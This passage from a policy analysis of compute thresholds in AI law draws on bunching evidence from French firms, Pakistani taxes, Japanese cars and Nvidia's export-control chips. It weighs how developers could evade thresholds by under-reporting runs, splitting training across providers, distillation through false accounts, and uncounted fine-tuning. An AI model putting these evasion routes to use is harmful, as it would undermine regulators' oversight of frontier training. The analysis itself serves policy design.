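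The formula also assumes that less counted compute means a weaker model. Developers may be able to replace some of it with work that a law does not count, such as training a separate teacher model. Suppose uncounted operations have the same effect as counted ones but cost a fraction p more. A developer can then stop at the line, buy uncounted operations for the rest and adjust the total to the higher price. Its loss becomes

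loss = a × (ln(1 + p) − p/r)

In the $100 million example, avoidance pays for runs up to about 1.33 times the line if the premium is 10%, and up to 1.74 times if it is 5%. At 2% it pays for a run of any size, because substitution then costs less in total than compliance. If the premium is above about 23%, substitution is no better than training a smaller model. The result therefore depends more on the cost of substitutes than on the exact cost of compliance.

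### Bunching under French and Pakistani rules

France has one of the best-known notches. A firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a minimum budget, form a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff and report its labour contracts to the government in detail every month. It also faces higher costs if it dismisses ten or more people at once. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used tax records covering about 2.2 million French firms a year from 1995 to 2007, and concentrated on the roughly 200,000 in manufacturing. The number of firms usually falls smoothly as firm size increases, but in the French records it bulged from about 46 employees, spiked at 49 and dropped sharply at 50.

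The bulge contained firms that were unusually productive for their size, as one would expect if some of them would otherwise have grown. Of the firms with exactly 49 employees, 12% still had 49 the next year, compared with 4% of those with 47 and 2% of those with 52.

Garicano and colleagues fitted a model in which better managers run larger firms and each firm chooses whether to cross the line. They estimated that the duties cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour, less a fixed amount slightly below one worker's annual wage. The duties therefore cost a firm with 50 employees about 21% of an average wage, or some €6,700 a year, which was around 0.4% of its wage bill. That was enough to keep some firms at 49 employees that would otherwise have been larger. In the fitted model, firms that did cross went straight to about 59 employees, so the gap extended about 20% above the line. The similarity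 to the 23% in the compute example is a coincidence, because the French cost recurs every year and grows with the workforce. In both cases, though, a small cost has a visible effect because profit changes slowly near the most profitable size.

Pakistan's income tax had notches because each bracket's rate applied to a person's whole income, so earning slightly more could leave someone with less after tax. At 300,000 rupees the rate for self-employed people rose by 2.5 percentage points, which added about 7,500 rupees to the tax bill. Anyone earning a few thousand rupees above that point would have kept more by earning exactly 300,000. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, examined about a million returns a year from 2006 to 2008 and estimated what the distribution of incomes would have been without the notches. Among the self-employed, the excess of taxpayers just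 below most notches was 16 to 44 times the estimated height of the distribution there. The bunching was larger where the tax jump was larger. When a 2008 reform replaced the notches for wage earners with kinks, their bunching disappeared, which is strong evidence that the notches had caused it.

Just above a notch, people could have raised their after-tax income by earning less, but 50–80% of the self-employed and about 90% of wage earners in these ranges did not. Kleven and Waseem estimate that without the frictions that kept people from responding, bunching would have been two to five times larger among the self-employed and ten times larger among wage earners. People who had filed returns before, or who showed other signs of understanding the tax system, were less likely to stay just above a notch.

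*Diffuse Bunching with Frictions*, by Anagol, Davids and colleagues, reports that small South African businesses with paid tax advisers bunched more sharply, mainly because they faced lower frictions. Large AI developers have lawyers, forecast their compute before a run begins and can set the number of training tokens precisely. If avoiding a compute threshold were profitable, inattention would hinder them much less than it did Pakistani taxpayers. A developer that finishes at 1.01 × 10^26 and pays millions of dollars to comply has probably decided that the threshold matters little to it, or expects to train the model further.

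### Smaller firms or smaller reported numbers

The French spike at 49 employees may not mean that firms stopped growing. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, point out that firms supplied their own employee counts for the tax records. Social security records list each employee's dates of work and hours, and false entries bring heavy fines. The researchers used those records to recalculate each firm's headcount, using the tax form's exact definition. The spike disappeared in the recalculated figures for 2006, and the results for other years were the same.

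They then compared the two counts for each firm from 2002 to 2015. The share of firms declaring fewer employees than they had rose from about 50% just below the line to about 70% at it. Firms with 50 employees were unusually likely to under-report by one, those with 51 by two, and so on, so that they declared 49, a pattern that honest mistakes would not produce.

Declaring fewer employees on the tax form carried little risk, because the number did not affect a firm's tax and no inspector relied on it. But it was often the only public figure for a firm's size, so unions and employees used it to judge whether the firm owed them a works council. The share of firms with a works council the following year jumped from about 25% to 60% when the declared headcount passed 49. There was almost no jump when the actual full-time workforce passed 49, although the legal duty depended on that figure. Firms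 that under-reported kept growing about as fast as the others.

Garicano and colleagues had considered false reporting and doubted that it explained much of their result. They argued that the authorities and unions knew about the incentive and that employers who lied risked large fines and prison. They also got similar cost estimates from the social security records. Their estimate does not depend only on the spike, because it comes mainly from the lower number of firms at all sizes above the line. Askenazy and colleagues do not directly refute that part of the argument. Their evidence is stronger on the spike itself, because they compared two counts of the same firms under one definition and found that much of the spike came from firms reporting that they were small, not from firms staying small.

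Pakistan's tax system shows a similar difference between self-reported and independently reported figures. Employers reported most wages, while self-employed people reported their own income and faced few audits. The self-employed bunched much more than wage earners. Kleven and Waseem attribute this mostly to frictions such as the difficulty of adjusting a salaried job, and they estimate about two-thirds of the wage earners' response was a real change in earnings.

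### Detection and decentralised training

Developers calculate their own training compute, so a company could also train above the line and report a figure below it. If the chance of being caught is q and the total penalty is P, hiding the run pays when q × P is less than the compliance cost. Suppose compliance costs $2 million. A single state fine of $1 million would not deter a company even if it were certain to be caught, though in practice it would probably commit several violations, face lawsuits and have to comply in the end. Under the AI Act, a company with $10 billion in turnover could be fined up to $300 million. At that maximum, hiding the run would pay only if the chance of detection were below about 0.7%.

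Misreporting the size of a training run is harder than falsely reporting 49 employees on a French tax form. Many employees know how large the run was, and the state laws protect those who report dangers. Cloud companies could also check, but they mainly see chip-hours. The chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B are consistent with any total up to 1.1 × 10^26 operations, almost three times what Meta reports. Customers may also use the same chips to train models and to run finished ones. Companies such as Google and Meta own large data centres, so for much of their training there may be no outside provider that could check.

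Decentralised training, in which a developer trains one model across several data centres, could make detection harder still. It does not reduce the compute that counts towards the state or EU thresholds, but it could help a company conceal a run. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a post by the policy writer Dean Ball published after the veto of SB 1047, describes how this could work under "know your customer" rules. Such rules require data centres to identify customers who buy very large amounts of computation. SB 1047 would have applied one to customers buying enough to train a covered model, and the Commerce Department had proposed a federal version. A developer that split a run of 10^26 operations equally among four unconnected providers would use only 2.5 × 10^25 at each, so none of them would see a run above the line.

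The technique is difficult at this scale. Chips must keep exchanging updates to billions or trillions of parameters during training, and the speed of light in fibre-optic cable limits how fast they can do this over long distances. When the post appeared, it was unclear whether a large run could be split among data centres with different owners or different types of chip. Splitting a run among one company's own sites is easier but hides less, because the same company controls all the records.

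Ball was not very worried that the leading American companies would use decentralised training to hide their runs. They have other reasons to want it. Five sites drawing two gigawatts each are easier to supply with power than one drawing ten. Universities could pool small clusters, and start-ups could rent spare capacity wherever it was cheap. Chinese developers want to make better use of the chips they can get under US export controls. If decentralised training becomes common for these reasons, a regulator won't be able to treat a split run as a sign of evasion. It would need reports from every provider and a way to link those about the same model, a much larger task than checking one customer's bill.

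### Moving value to what the rule does not measure

Firms can also comply with a rule while changing something it doesn't measure. Pakistan taxed people at higher rates on all their income if more than half of it came from self-employment. Kleven and Waseem found unusually many taxpayers just below the 50% mark and unusually few just above it, which suggests that people were shifting income between self-employment and other income. The 2023 executive order's lower threshold for biological models made a similar shift possible.

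Japan's fuel-economy rules led carmakers to make some cars heavier. The rules set easier targets for heavier vehicles, and the target dropped in steps at particular weights. A carmaker could therefore qualify a car just under one of these weights for an easier target by adding a few kilograms. In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, Ito and Sallee (2018) studied the resulting bunching of cars just above these weights. E2e's *Working Papers*, a page of summaries from an energy-efficiency research group, reports that the policy made 10% of Japanese vehicles heavier, by an average of 110 kilograms, or about 10% of their weight. The data covered ten years and two changes in the rules.

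Unlike the French headcounts, the car weights could not be explained by false declarations alone, because the researchers also traced how particular models were redesigned over time. The rules were meant to save fuel, but the government had tied the target to weight, and carmakers responded by changing weight. One part of the Japanese policy also offered an incentive based on both weight and fuel economy, so a carmaker could qualify by changing either or both.

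US export controls on chips are the closest case to AI training, because they also involve a technical line and a few large companies. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell a chip to China if the chip reached both of two limits. One was a processing score of 4,800, which is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The other was a rate of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 had a score of 4,992 and a rate of 600, so it needed a licence.

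Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. It also made the H800, a version of the faster H100 with the rate cut from 900 to 400. Both chips stayed below the line because a chip had to exceed both the processing limit and the data-rate limit to cross it. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, working around the slower connections.

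In October 2023 the department dropped the test for data exchange and set new limits on processing power, both in total and relative to chip size. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a processing score of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which controls began for chips that densely packed. Its computing speed was only about 15% of the H100's, but it had more memory and could read from it faster. Memory speed matters a lot when running a finished model, so the H20 was much more useful for that purpose than you would expect from its processing score.

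Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned in December 2023 that her department would act immediately against any chip redesigned around a particular line. The government did not require a licence for Nvidia's H20 until April 2025, and it began to grant licences later that year. Nvidia broke no rule by selling these chips. Each time the department moved the line, Nvidia designed a chip just below it that kept as much as possible of what the rule did not limit, and officials then took a year or more to respond.

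### Which of these lessons apply to training compute

Without a licence, Nvidia could not sell chips above the line to one of its largest markets. In the notch model this is a very large K, which makes deep cuts in performance worthwhile. A transparency report under SB 53 costs little by comparison, so the chip case is a poor guide to how far a developer would cut its compute to escape that law, though a better one to what a company would do under a law that could block a model's release.

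The shift towards unmeasured qualities also applies to AI, at any level of cost. Just as a chip designer facing a limit on processing can improve memory, a model developer facing a limit on training operations can spend more on teacher models, data or longer reasoning when people use the model. The French pattern of false reports also applies where nobody checks the figure, though an AI company would find it harder to hide the truth from its own staff.

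A developer that passes 10^26 operations cannot reduce the model's total afterwards, whereas a French firm that passes 50 employees can shrink again and a Pakistani taxpayer starts afresh every year. Later upgrades also count towards the total, so a company trying to stay below the line must leave room for them. If it planned two upgrades of 10^25 operations each, it would have to stop the original training at 8 × 10^25. Avoidance might therefore produce a loose group of models well below the line at first release, rather than a spike just beneath it.

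There are also far fewer AI developers. Garicano and colleagues could see a spike at one exact headcount because they had millions of firms, and Kleven and Waseem had about a million taxpayers a year, but only a small number of companies can afford runs near 10^26. Suppose developers' preferred runs were spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from 10^26 to 10^27. With a cutoff of 1.23, only about 9% of them would be close enough to the line for avoidance to be worthwhile. Under a strict law with a cutoff of 2.03, about 31% would be. Among a dozen models, 9% is about one model, too few to show up as bunching even if the developer had trimmed its run because of the law.

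## Experiments on distillation

Distillation is the best-known substitute for counted training compute, because learning from a teacher's outputs usually takes so few operations.

### How a student learns from a teacher

A developer needs a teacher, usually a large and capable model, and a student, usually a smaller pre-trained model. The developer gives the teacher many prompts, such as maths problems or programming tasks, and records its answers. It may throw away answers that fail a check, such as code that doesn't run. It then trains the student to predict the teacher's text token by token, as models learn to predict ordinary text in pre-training.

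A developer that owns the teacher can train the student on the teacher's probabilities as well as its text. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. After "The bridge is closed because of", a teacher might give 40% to "repairs", 25% to "flooding" and 10% to "ice", whereas an ordinary document shows only the word its writer used. A student that learns to match all these probabilities gets more information from each token. Geoffrey Hinton and co-authors named this method distillation in 2015. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, by Pistillo and Villalobos, cites them for the idea that one small model can learn what a very large model, or several separate models, have learned.

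In a newer variant of distillation, the student attempts each problem and the teacher grades the attempt. In Alibaba's tests of its Qwen3 models, students trained this way scored 74.4% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 55.0% for students trained on recorded answers. The newer method used about a tenth as much compute as reinforcement learning.

Distillation saves compute mostly by skipping the search for solutions. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and most of the computation goes into attempts that fail. A teacher that has already done this search can write out a working solution for the student to learn. Search has become a major use of compute. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American companies now devote more than half of their computing resources to techniques related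 to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024.

### Experiments with small students

DeepSeek released small distilled versions of its reasoning model R1 in 2025. Hindustan Times reports that one small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 examples generated by its strongest model.

Distillation of this kind adds almost nothing to a student's counted compute. If each example had 5,000 tokens and the student had 7 billion parameters, one pass through the examples would take roughly 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9), or about 1.7 × 10^20 operations. Pre-training the same student on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10^23, nearly 4,000 times as much. Whether distillation helps a developer near 10^26 depends on whether a student pre-trained with, say, 9 × 10^25 operations could match a model trained with several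 times as many. The experiments below used far smaller students, so applying their results to models near the threshold is an extrapolation.

In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on reasoning written by three commercial models. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and MATH, a harder set of competition problems.

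| Training given to the student | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

Training on written reasoning instead of bare answers raised the student's scores by a very large margin on the easy problems, but by only one to five points on the hard ones. The untrained model's near-zero scores suggest that it often failed to answer in a form the test could grade, so some of the gain may come from better formatting.

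A student model that is already good gains much less from distillation. *DistillGuard* (2026) distilled Qwen3-14B into Qwen2.5-7B, an older and smaller Alibaba model. The student's score on a 500-problem version of MATH went from 68.4% to 67.8%, and its score on a coding test fell from 94.5% to 91.5%. Its rating for conversation improved slightly. Training it on answers alone, without the reasoning, lowered its maths score to 31.4%. Each experiment took about 15 hours on one chip. Even an H100 running at peak speed for that long would perform only about 5 × 10^19 operations, so the compute required would not deter anyone from trying.

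### Why students fall short of their teachers

A small model can learn only so much from a teacher. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), the teacher was a procedure that made between 3 and 85 calls to a language model per problem, with each call branching into several more. The teacher improved almost every time the number of calls increased, but the student, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, showed no clear trend. Changing the mix of training data or training for longer did not bring the student up to the teacher's level, and adjusting all of its parameters instead of a few helped only a little. A student with 4 billion parameters did pass the teacher, but a model that size needs more than twice as many operations for the same number of tokens, and they all count towards a legal threshold.

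The gap between student and teacher is smaller on a narrow task. *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026) combined the scores of five leading commercial models to predict which parts of a document readers pay attention to, then trained student models on those scores for 10,000 documents. A student with 8 billion parameters kept 90% of the five models' combined knowledge of the task, matching the best of them but performing slightly below the combination. A student with 150 million parameters kept 63% of the combined advantage.

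Some reported gains from distillation come from how the test is graded. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) describes a student model whose AIME score seemed to rise from 14.2% to 25.8% when the grading program took the last number in a short response as the answer. With stricter checking, the score rose only from 18.3% to 19.2%. The token limit had cut off the student's reasoning before it reached an answer, so the program often graded a number from the middle of a calculation. Small gains in distillation papers deserve caution unless the researchers tested the undistilled model under the same rules.

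### How large the saving is

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar ways of reusing models can cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of up to about 10. The saving is smaller in the data they plot, which come from experiments with a method called MiniLLM. The best distilled models there matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5.

Their larger figure relies on several students that are smaller than their teachers. TinyBERT is 7.5 times smaller than the language model BERT, DistilBERT is 40% smaller, and Orca, which learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4, used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. They also cite MiniMA, which its developers distilled from a Llama 2 model with 50 times less compute. But the experiments above show that a student ten times smaller than its teacher is usually less capable, so ten is better read as an upper bound.

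A 2.5-fold saving in compute would let a developer fit the equivalent of a 2.5 × 10^26 run under the 10^26 threshold, and a tenfold saving would let it fit the equivalent of a 10^27 run. Even the smaller of these runs is about twice 1.23 × 10^26, the size above which cutting back was no longer worthwhile in the earlier $100 million example. But neither saving counts the compute used to train the teacher, and a developer that has to train its own may save nothing overall.

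### The two legal routes

Pistillo and Villalobos describe two ways to use distillation to get around a threshold. In one, a company uses a model below the threshold as a teacher to produce a better model that would normally cross the threshold but now stays below it. Suppose the first model took 6 × 10^25 operations and the better one would normally take 1.5 × 10^26. If distillation saved 60%, the better model would also take 6 × 10^25. Neither model would reach the American threshold, although the company would have used 1.2 × 10^26 operations on the two.

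The state laws would probably permit this, since they count only the training done on each model. In the EU both models would be above the 10^25 threshold, so the route could work there only at a smaller scale.

This route has a technical weakness, which is that the existing model is less capable than the one the company wants, and students rarely surpass their teachers. A larger student might, as one did in the Qwen3 experiment, but training it would use up the compute the company was trying to save. The company could also continue with reinforcement learning after distillation, but that compute would count towards the threshold. By itself, distillation is much better at producing a low-compute copy of the company's current model than at producing its next one.

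In the other route, which Harned describes for the EU, the company sells only the student and never releases the teacher, which is above the compute threshold. This makes more technical sense because the teacher is stronger than the student. Pistillo and Villalobos call the unreleased teacher "Incognito". They wrote before the current state laws existed, and warned that the route's success would depend on whether authorities check for models that a company does not deploy.

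California, New York and Illinois have since closed much of this gap, because their laws also cover a teacher model used only inside the company. The company is still subject to these laws, though it avoids the transparency report on the student model.

The EU's rules are less clear about a teacher model that stays inside the company, because they apply to models placed on the EU market. The AI Act's recitals treat a provider's own model as on the market if the provider builds it into a product sold there. They make an exception for models used only in internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others. The recitals do not mention distillation in this context. A regulator could argue that a teacher is essential to the student it trained, and the company could reply that customers never use the teacher.

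| Law | Own teacher below the line | Own teacher above the line, kept in-house | Another company's teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois | Neither the student nor the company is covered | Company and teacher covered; no transparency report for the student | Neither the student nor the company is covered |
| AI Act | Student covered if its own total, including synthetic data, passes 10^25, or if the Commission designates it | Same for the student; teacher's status unclear | Same for the student |
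| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Neither covered | Teacher covered before training; student probably not | Student probably not covered |
| RAISE Act, first text | Neither covered | Student covered if distillation cost over $5 million | Student within the definition above $5 million, but duties fell only on large developers |

The table assumes that the student's own counted compute is below the relevant US threshold and that the company has trained no other covered model. A company that wants to avoid the state laws entirely therefore has to distill from a teacher that someone else trained.

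### Learning from another company's model

Chinese developers have done this on a large scale, though the evidence suggests their motive was a shortage of chips, not American compute thresholds. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, told a US Senate committee that Anthropic had reported DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax for using over 24,000 accounts in more than 16 million interactions that it judged to be distillation attempts (Toner, 2026). In September 2026 Anthropic reported a much larger total, which was more than 180 million messages collected by five Chinese companies in five months, according to Hindustan Times. These are accusations by a company with a commercial interest in stopping the practice.

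The company that owns the teacher supplies most of the compute the teacher uses. As CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes, the data is generated on American infrastructure, which leaves the Chinese developers' own chips free for other work. Even if a law counted the compute used to generate the data, it would add little to the student's total. Suppose each of 16 million exchanges produced 5,000 tokens from a teacher with a trillion active parameters. At 2 operations per parameter for each token, generating the data would take about 1.6 × 10^23 operations, or 1.6% of the EU threshold. The token and parameter counts are guesses, but the result would have to be more than 60 times higher to reach the threshold.

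The number of outputs limits what a follower gains. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), so does the follower's compute for training the student.

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that the gap is about six to seven months and would be about 13 to 14 months if China could not follow closely after American companies.

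The longer figure comes largely from the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank. Leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones. Based on the past relation between compute and capability, the institute estimated that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then used evidence such as DeepSeek's R1 experiments to estimate that distillation closes about 6.5 months of that gap. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares this to having four times as many chips. This holds if each doubling of compute is worth the same number of months, because a factor of 16 is four doublings and half of that gap is two doublings, or a factor of four.

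A fourfold saving in training compute would be larger than the MiniLLM result and well under Pistillo and Villalobos's upper bound. It would let a developer using just under 10^26 operations match a model trained with about 4 × 10^26, but only if the developer had access to a teacher model at least that capable.

Distillation may not account for the whole 6.5 months. If the lead from compute is 13 months and distillation recovers 6.5, distillation explains nearly all the difference between the expected gap and the observed one. Almost none is then left to be explained by hiring, published research or Chinese companies' own innovations. ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", after a cyclist riding in another's wake, because followers benefit from more than distillation. They can also buy reinforcement learning environments (the practice tasks and graders that models train on) months later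 at a much lower price, or copy efficiency methods that others have proved. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that the total benefit is somewhat more than 6.5 months. If so, the lead from compute alone must also be longer than the institute estimated.

Other spillovers can be fast. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release despite limited public information. Besides distillation, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, list smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models to speed up research. They still think distillation deserves particular attention because it may have a large influence and is relatively easy to restrict.

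Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* is more sceptical. It describes most distillation as fairly benign data processing, in which a developer uses many tokens from another model to clean and improve text it already has, and calls the effect of the reported campaigns very mixed. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes before they restrict it.

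A recent crackdown on distillation offers a partial test. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide more of their models' reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this and other measures have cut the data distillers harvest by 90–99%. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap could widen from 3–6 months to about 9. The United States had also tightened rules on renting chips abroad, so a wider gap would not show which measure caused it. Hiding the reasoning may also matter less for programming, because customers can still see the model's code and actions. They can run the code to check it, then train on the successful examples. MiniMax's campaign focused on this kind of work and accounted for about 13 million of the first 16 million exchanges.

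### Can followers overtake?

*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on distillation, says the method can preserve selected skills in a smaller model but cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly reached a similar view and, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. A Chinese outlet paraphrased him as saying that distillation could keep closing the gap but would struggle to get ahead.

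A White House memorandum of April 2026 made the same point about unauthorized distillation, saying that the resulting models match the originals only on selected tests. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this no longer consistently held, citing the cybersecurity abilities of the Chinese model GLM 5.1. Both positions can be right, because a company can distil a rival's skills and then add its own training, and the final model may beat the teacher in areas where the company did more work. One strong area may be enough to matter for a law on dangerous capabilities, even if the model is weaker overall.

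### Counting the teacher's compute

Pistillo and Villalobos propose that a law cover every student whose teacher exceeded the threshold, whether or not the company released the teacher. This would close the Incognito route, but it could also cover very weak models. If one of the commercial teachers in the Llama experiment exceeded the threshold, the rule would cover a student that solves about one in six competition problems. The $5 million minimum in New York's first text would have reduced this problem.

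The counting rule that Casper and colleagues propose would also stop a company from hiding the computation used to train its own teacher model. If a developer buys access to another company's teacher, the rule counts only the computation behind the developer's queries, not the teacher's whole training. By the rough calculation above, this is small, so the rule would do little about a company that distills a competitor's model.

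The practical objection is that an outsider cannot know how much compute a secretive competitor used. Casper and colleagues accept that developers often won't know even how much compute their own queries used, and would allow documented estimates based on context and the market price of compute. A separate dollar threshold for purchases would help, because the bill is easy to audit. Estimating the training compute of a closed model is much harder, and Epoch AI's least certain estimates have error bands too wide to be useful near a threshold.

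A rule like Pistillo and Villalobos's requires less information, because the student model's developer only has to know whether the teacher was above the compute threshold. The state laws make this easier to find out by requiring companies to publish a transparency report when they release a frontier model. An honest customer could usually check, but a company that collects outputs through thousands of false accounts would have little reason to admit which teacher it used.

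Their alternative avoids the question by lowering the threshold about tenfold, to 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in the EU, for any model made by distillation or similar reuse. A regulator would need to know only that the developer had used such a method. But developers now use model-written text so widely that the lower figure could become the normal threshold, and it would apply equally to models that gained little from their teachers and models that gained a lot. The tenfold reduction also assumes that the largest saving is typical. With the 2.5-fold saving in the MiniLLM data, the equivalent American threshold would be 4 × 10^25.

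## Experiments on fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and reuse of models

A developer can also make a model more capable by training it further, or build its next model from an existing one. Most of the compute used for this counts towards the model's own total under the state laws and the AI Act, but a distilled model's total leaves out the compute used to train its teacher. Near a threshold, these methods help only if each operation improves the model more than it would in ordinary pre-training, or if the model benefits from earlier compute that the law does not count.

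### Post-training gains as equivalent compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, published by Tom Davidson and co-authors in December 2023, offers a way to compare such gains. It surveys techniques that developers apply after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a web browser, writing better prompts or choosing the best of several answers. The techniques improved scores on different tests, so the paper converts each improvement into a "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. Most gains were above fivefold and some above twentyfold, in line with Heim and Koessler's estimate.

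If fine-tuning raises a model's score on a programming test from 40% to 55%, and reaching 55% without it would take five times the training compute, the compute-equivalent gain is 5. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 1% of that for fine-tuning would have used about 8.1 × 10^25 in total, but on that test its model would perform like one trained with 4 × 10^26.

A technique's gain applies only to the task tested, because a model that has learned to browse the web is no better at mental arithmetic. Gains from several techniques may not multiply when the techniques are combined. Pistillo and Villalobos, in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, also caution that estimates of these gains come from experiments designed for other purposes. Several of the surveyed techniques, such as choosing among answers, involve no training and so add nothing to the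 training-compute count.

### Fine-tuning

Pistillo and Villalobos compare three families of models before and after fine-tuning. The Bloomz and Flan models were fine-tuned to follow instructions, and Minerva was fine-tuned on mathematics. Fine-tuning used less than 10% of each model's original training compute, and the largest improvements were on narrow tasks. In most cases, fine-tuning improves abilities a model already has and adds few new general ones. One exception is UL2R, a method that continues training with a different mix of prediction exercises. It greatly improved results on later tasks using 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute.

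Pistillo and Villalobos wanted to separate ordinary fine-tuning from what they call disguised retraining. They started from *Chinchilla*, a 2022 scaling-law study, in which a model's loss varied by about 1% by chance. To be 95% confident of a real improvement, a developer would need the loss to fall by about 2%. On the study's curve, where loss falls with roughly the 0.15 power of compute, that takes

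0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4% more compute. They rounded this to 15% and proposed that the United States count fine-tuning only above that share.

The figure comes from ordinary pre-training, so it is a poor guide to training on chosen examples, which can improve a particular skill much more. Using it as a minimum for counting fine-tuning would also leave a gap at the threshold. A developer could add 1.3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning to a model pre-trained with 9 × 10^25, and the count would stay at 9 × 10^25 instead of rising to 1.03 × 10^26. The state laws set no such minimum, so all of the developer's fine-tuning counts. A minimum would help regulators by excluding small modifications. By the end of 2024, Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama, most of them made with trivial amounts of compute.

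### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check each attempt, by comparing the final answer with the correct one or by running the code. Writing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter and training on it about 6, so a developer who trains on every attempt uses roughly 8 operations per parameter for each token. For a model with 400 billion active parameters, 10^25 operations would be enough for about 3 trillion tokens, or some 300 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each.

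In 2025 Epoch AI, writing with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, estimated how much early reasoning models gained from their extra training. OpenAI's o1, in its high-effort setting, scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, o1 scored 95% and GPT-4o scored 50%. The extra training probably used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Epoch AI thought that using the same compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference. By that estimate, o1's extra training would also have been below the 15% minimum, so it would not have counted.

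The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 from GPT-4o, and because o1 reasons at length before answering, so part of its advantage comes from compute that customers pay for at the time of use. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a clearer case because its starting model is known. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which used about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training.

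Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. A developer that began with a tenth as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training would need only one tenfold increase to make them equal. After that, reinforcement learning compute could grow only about as fast as total training compute.

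Public figures for 2026 are much less specific. Hindustan Times reports that American companies devote over half their computing resources to techniques related to reinforcement learning, but this figure covers whole companies, including experiments, and does not give the split within one model's training. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations. If he was counting all stages of training, reinforcement learning for those models was also below that figure, but its share could have been a tenth or most of the total.

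Because the state laws count compute from both stages, a developer that pre-trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations can use another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning before reaching the 10^26 threshold. The developer can still benefit from shifting compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning, as long as an extra operation improves the model more in reinforcement learning than in pre-training. It cannot shift all of its compute, because reinforcement learning depends on a strong base model.

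Some of the computing that supports training may not count toward the thresholds. When no program can check an answer, a developer often trains a separate reward model to grade attempts, which can require generating and processing millions of responses. Moonshot AI used models to create practice environments for Kimi K2, including the tools, tasks and grading rules. The state laws list neither kind of work. Epoch AI says existing rules leave out reward models, but the AI Act's recital covers all activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, which seems broad enough to include them.

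### Equal loss, different ability

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed the company's pre-training loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed that developers agree on limits on AI development based partly on such figures. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's own figures and argued that loss misses what reinforcement learning adds. Kaplan's figures for Claude and GPT models show how much ability can change while pre-training loss stays the same.

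Both companies measured loss on text they had kept out of training. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.904 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 2.5 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 0.876 means about 2.4.

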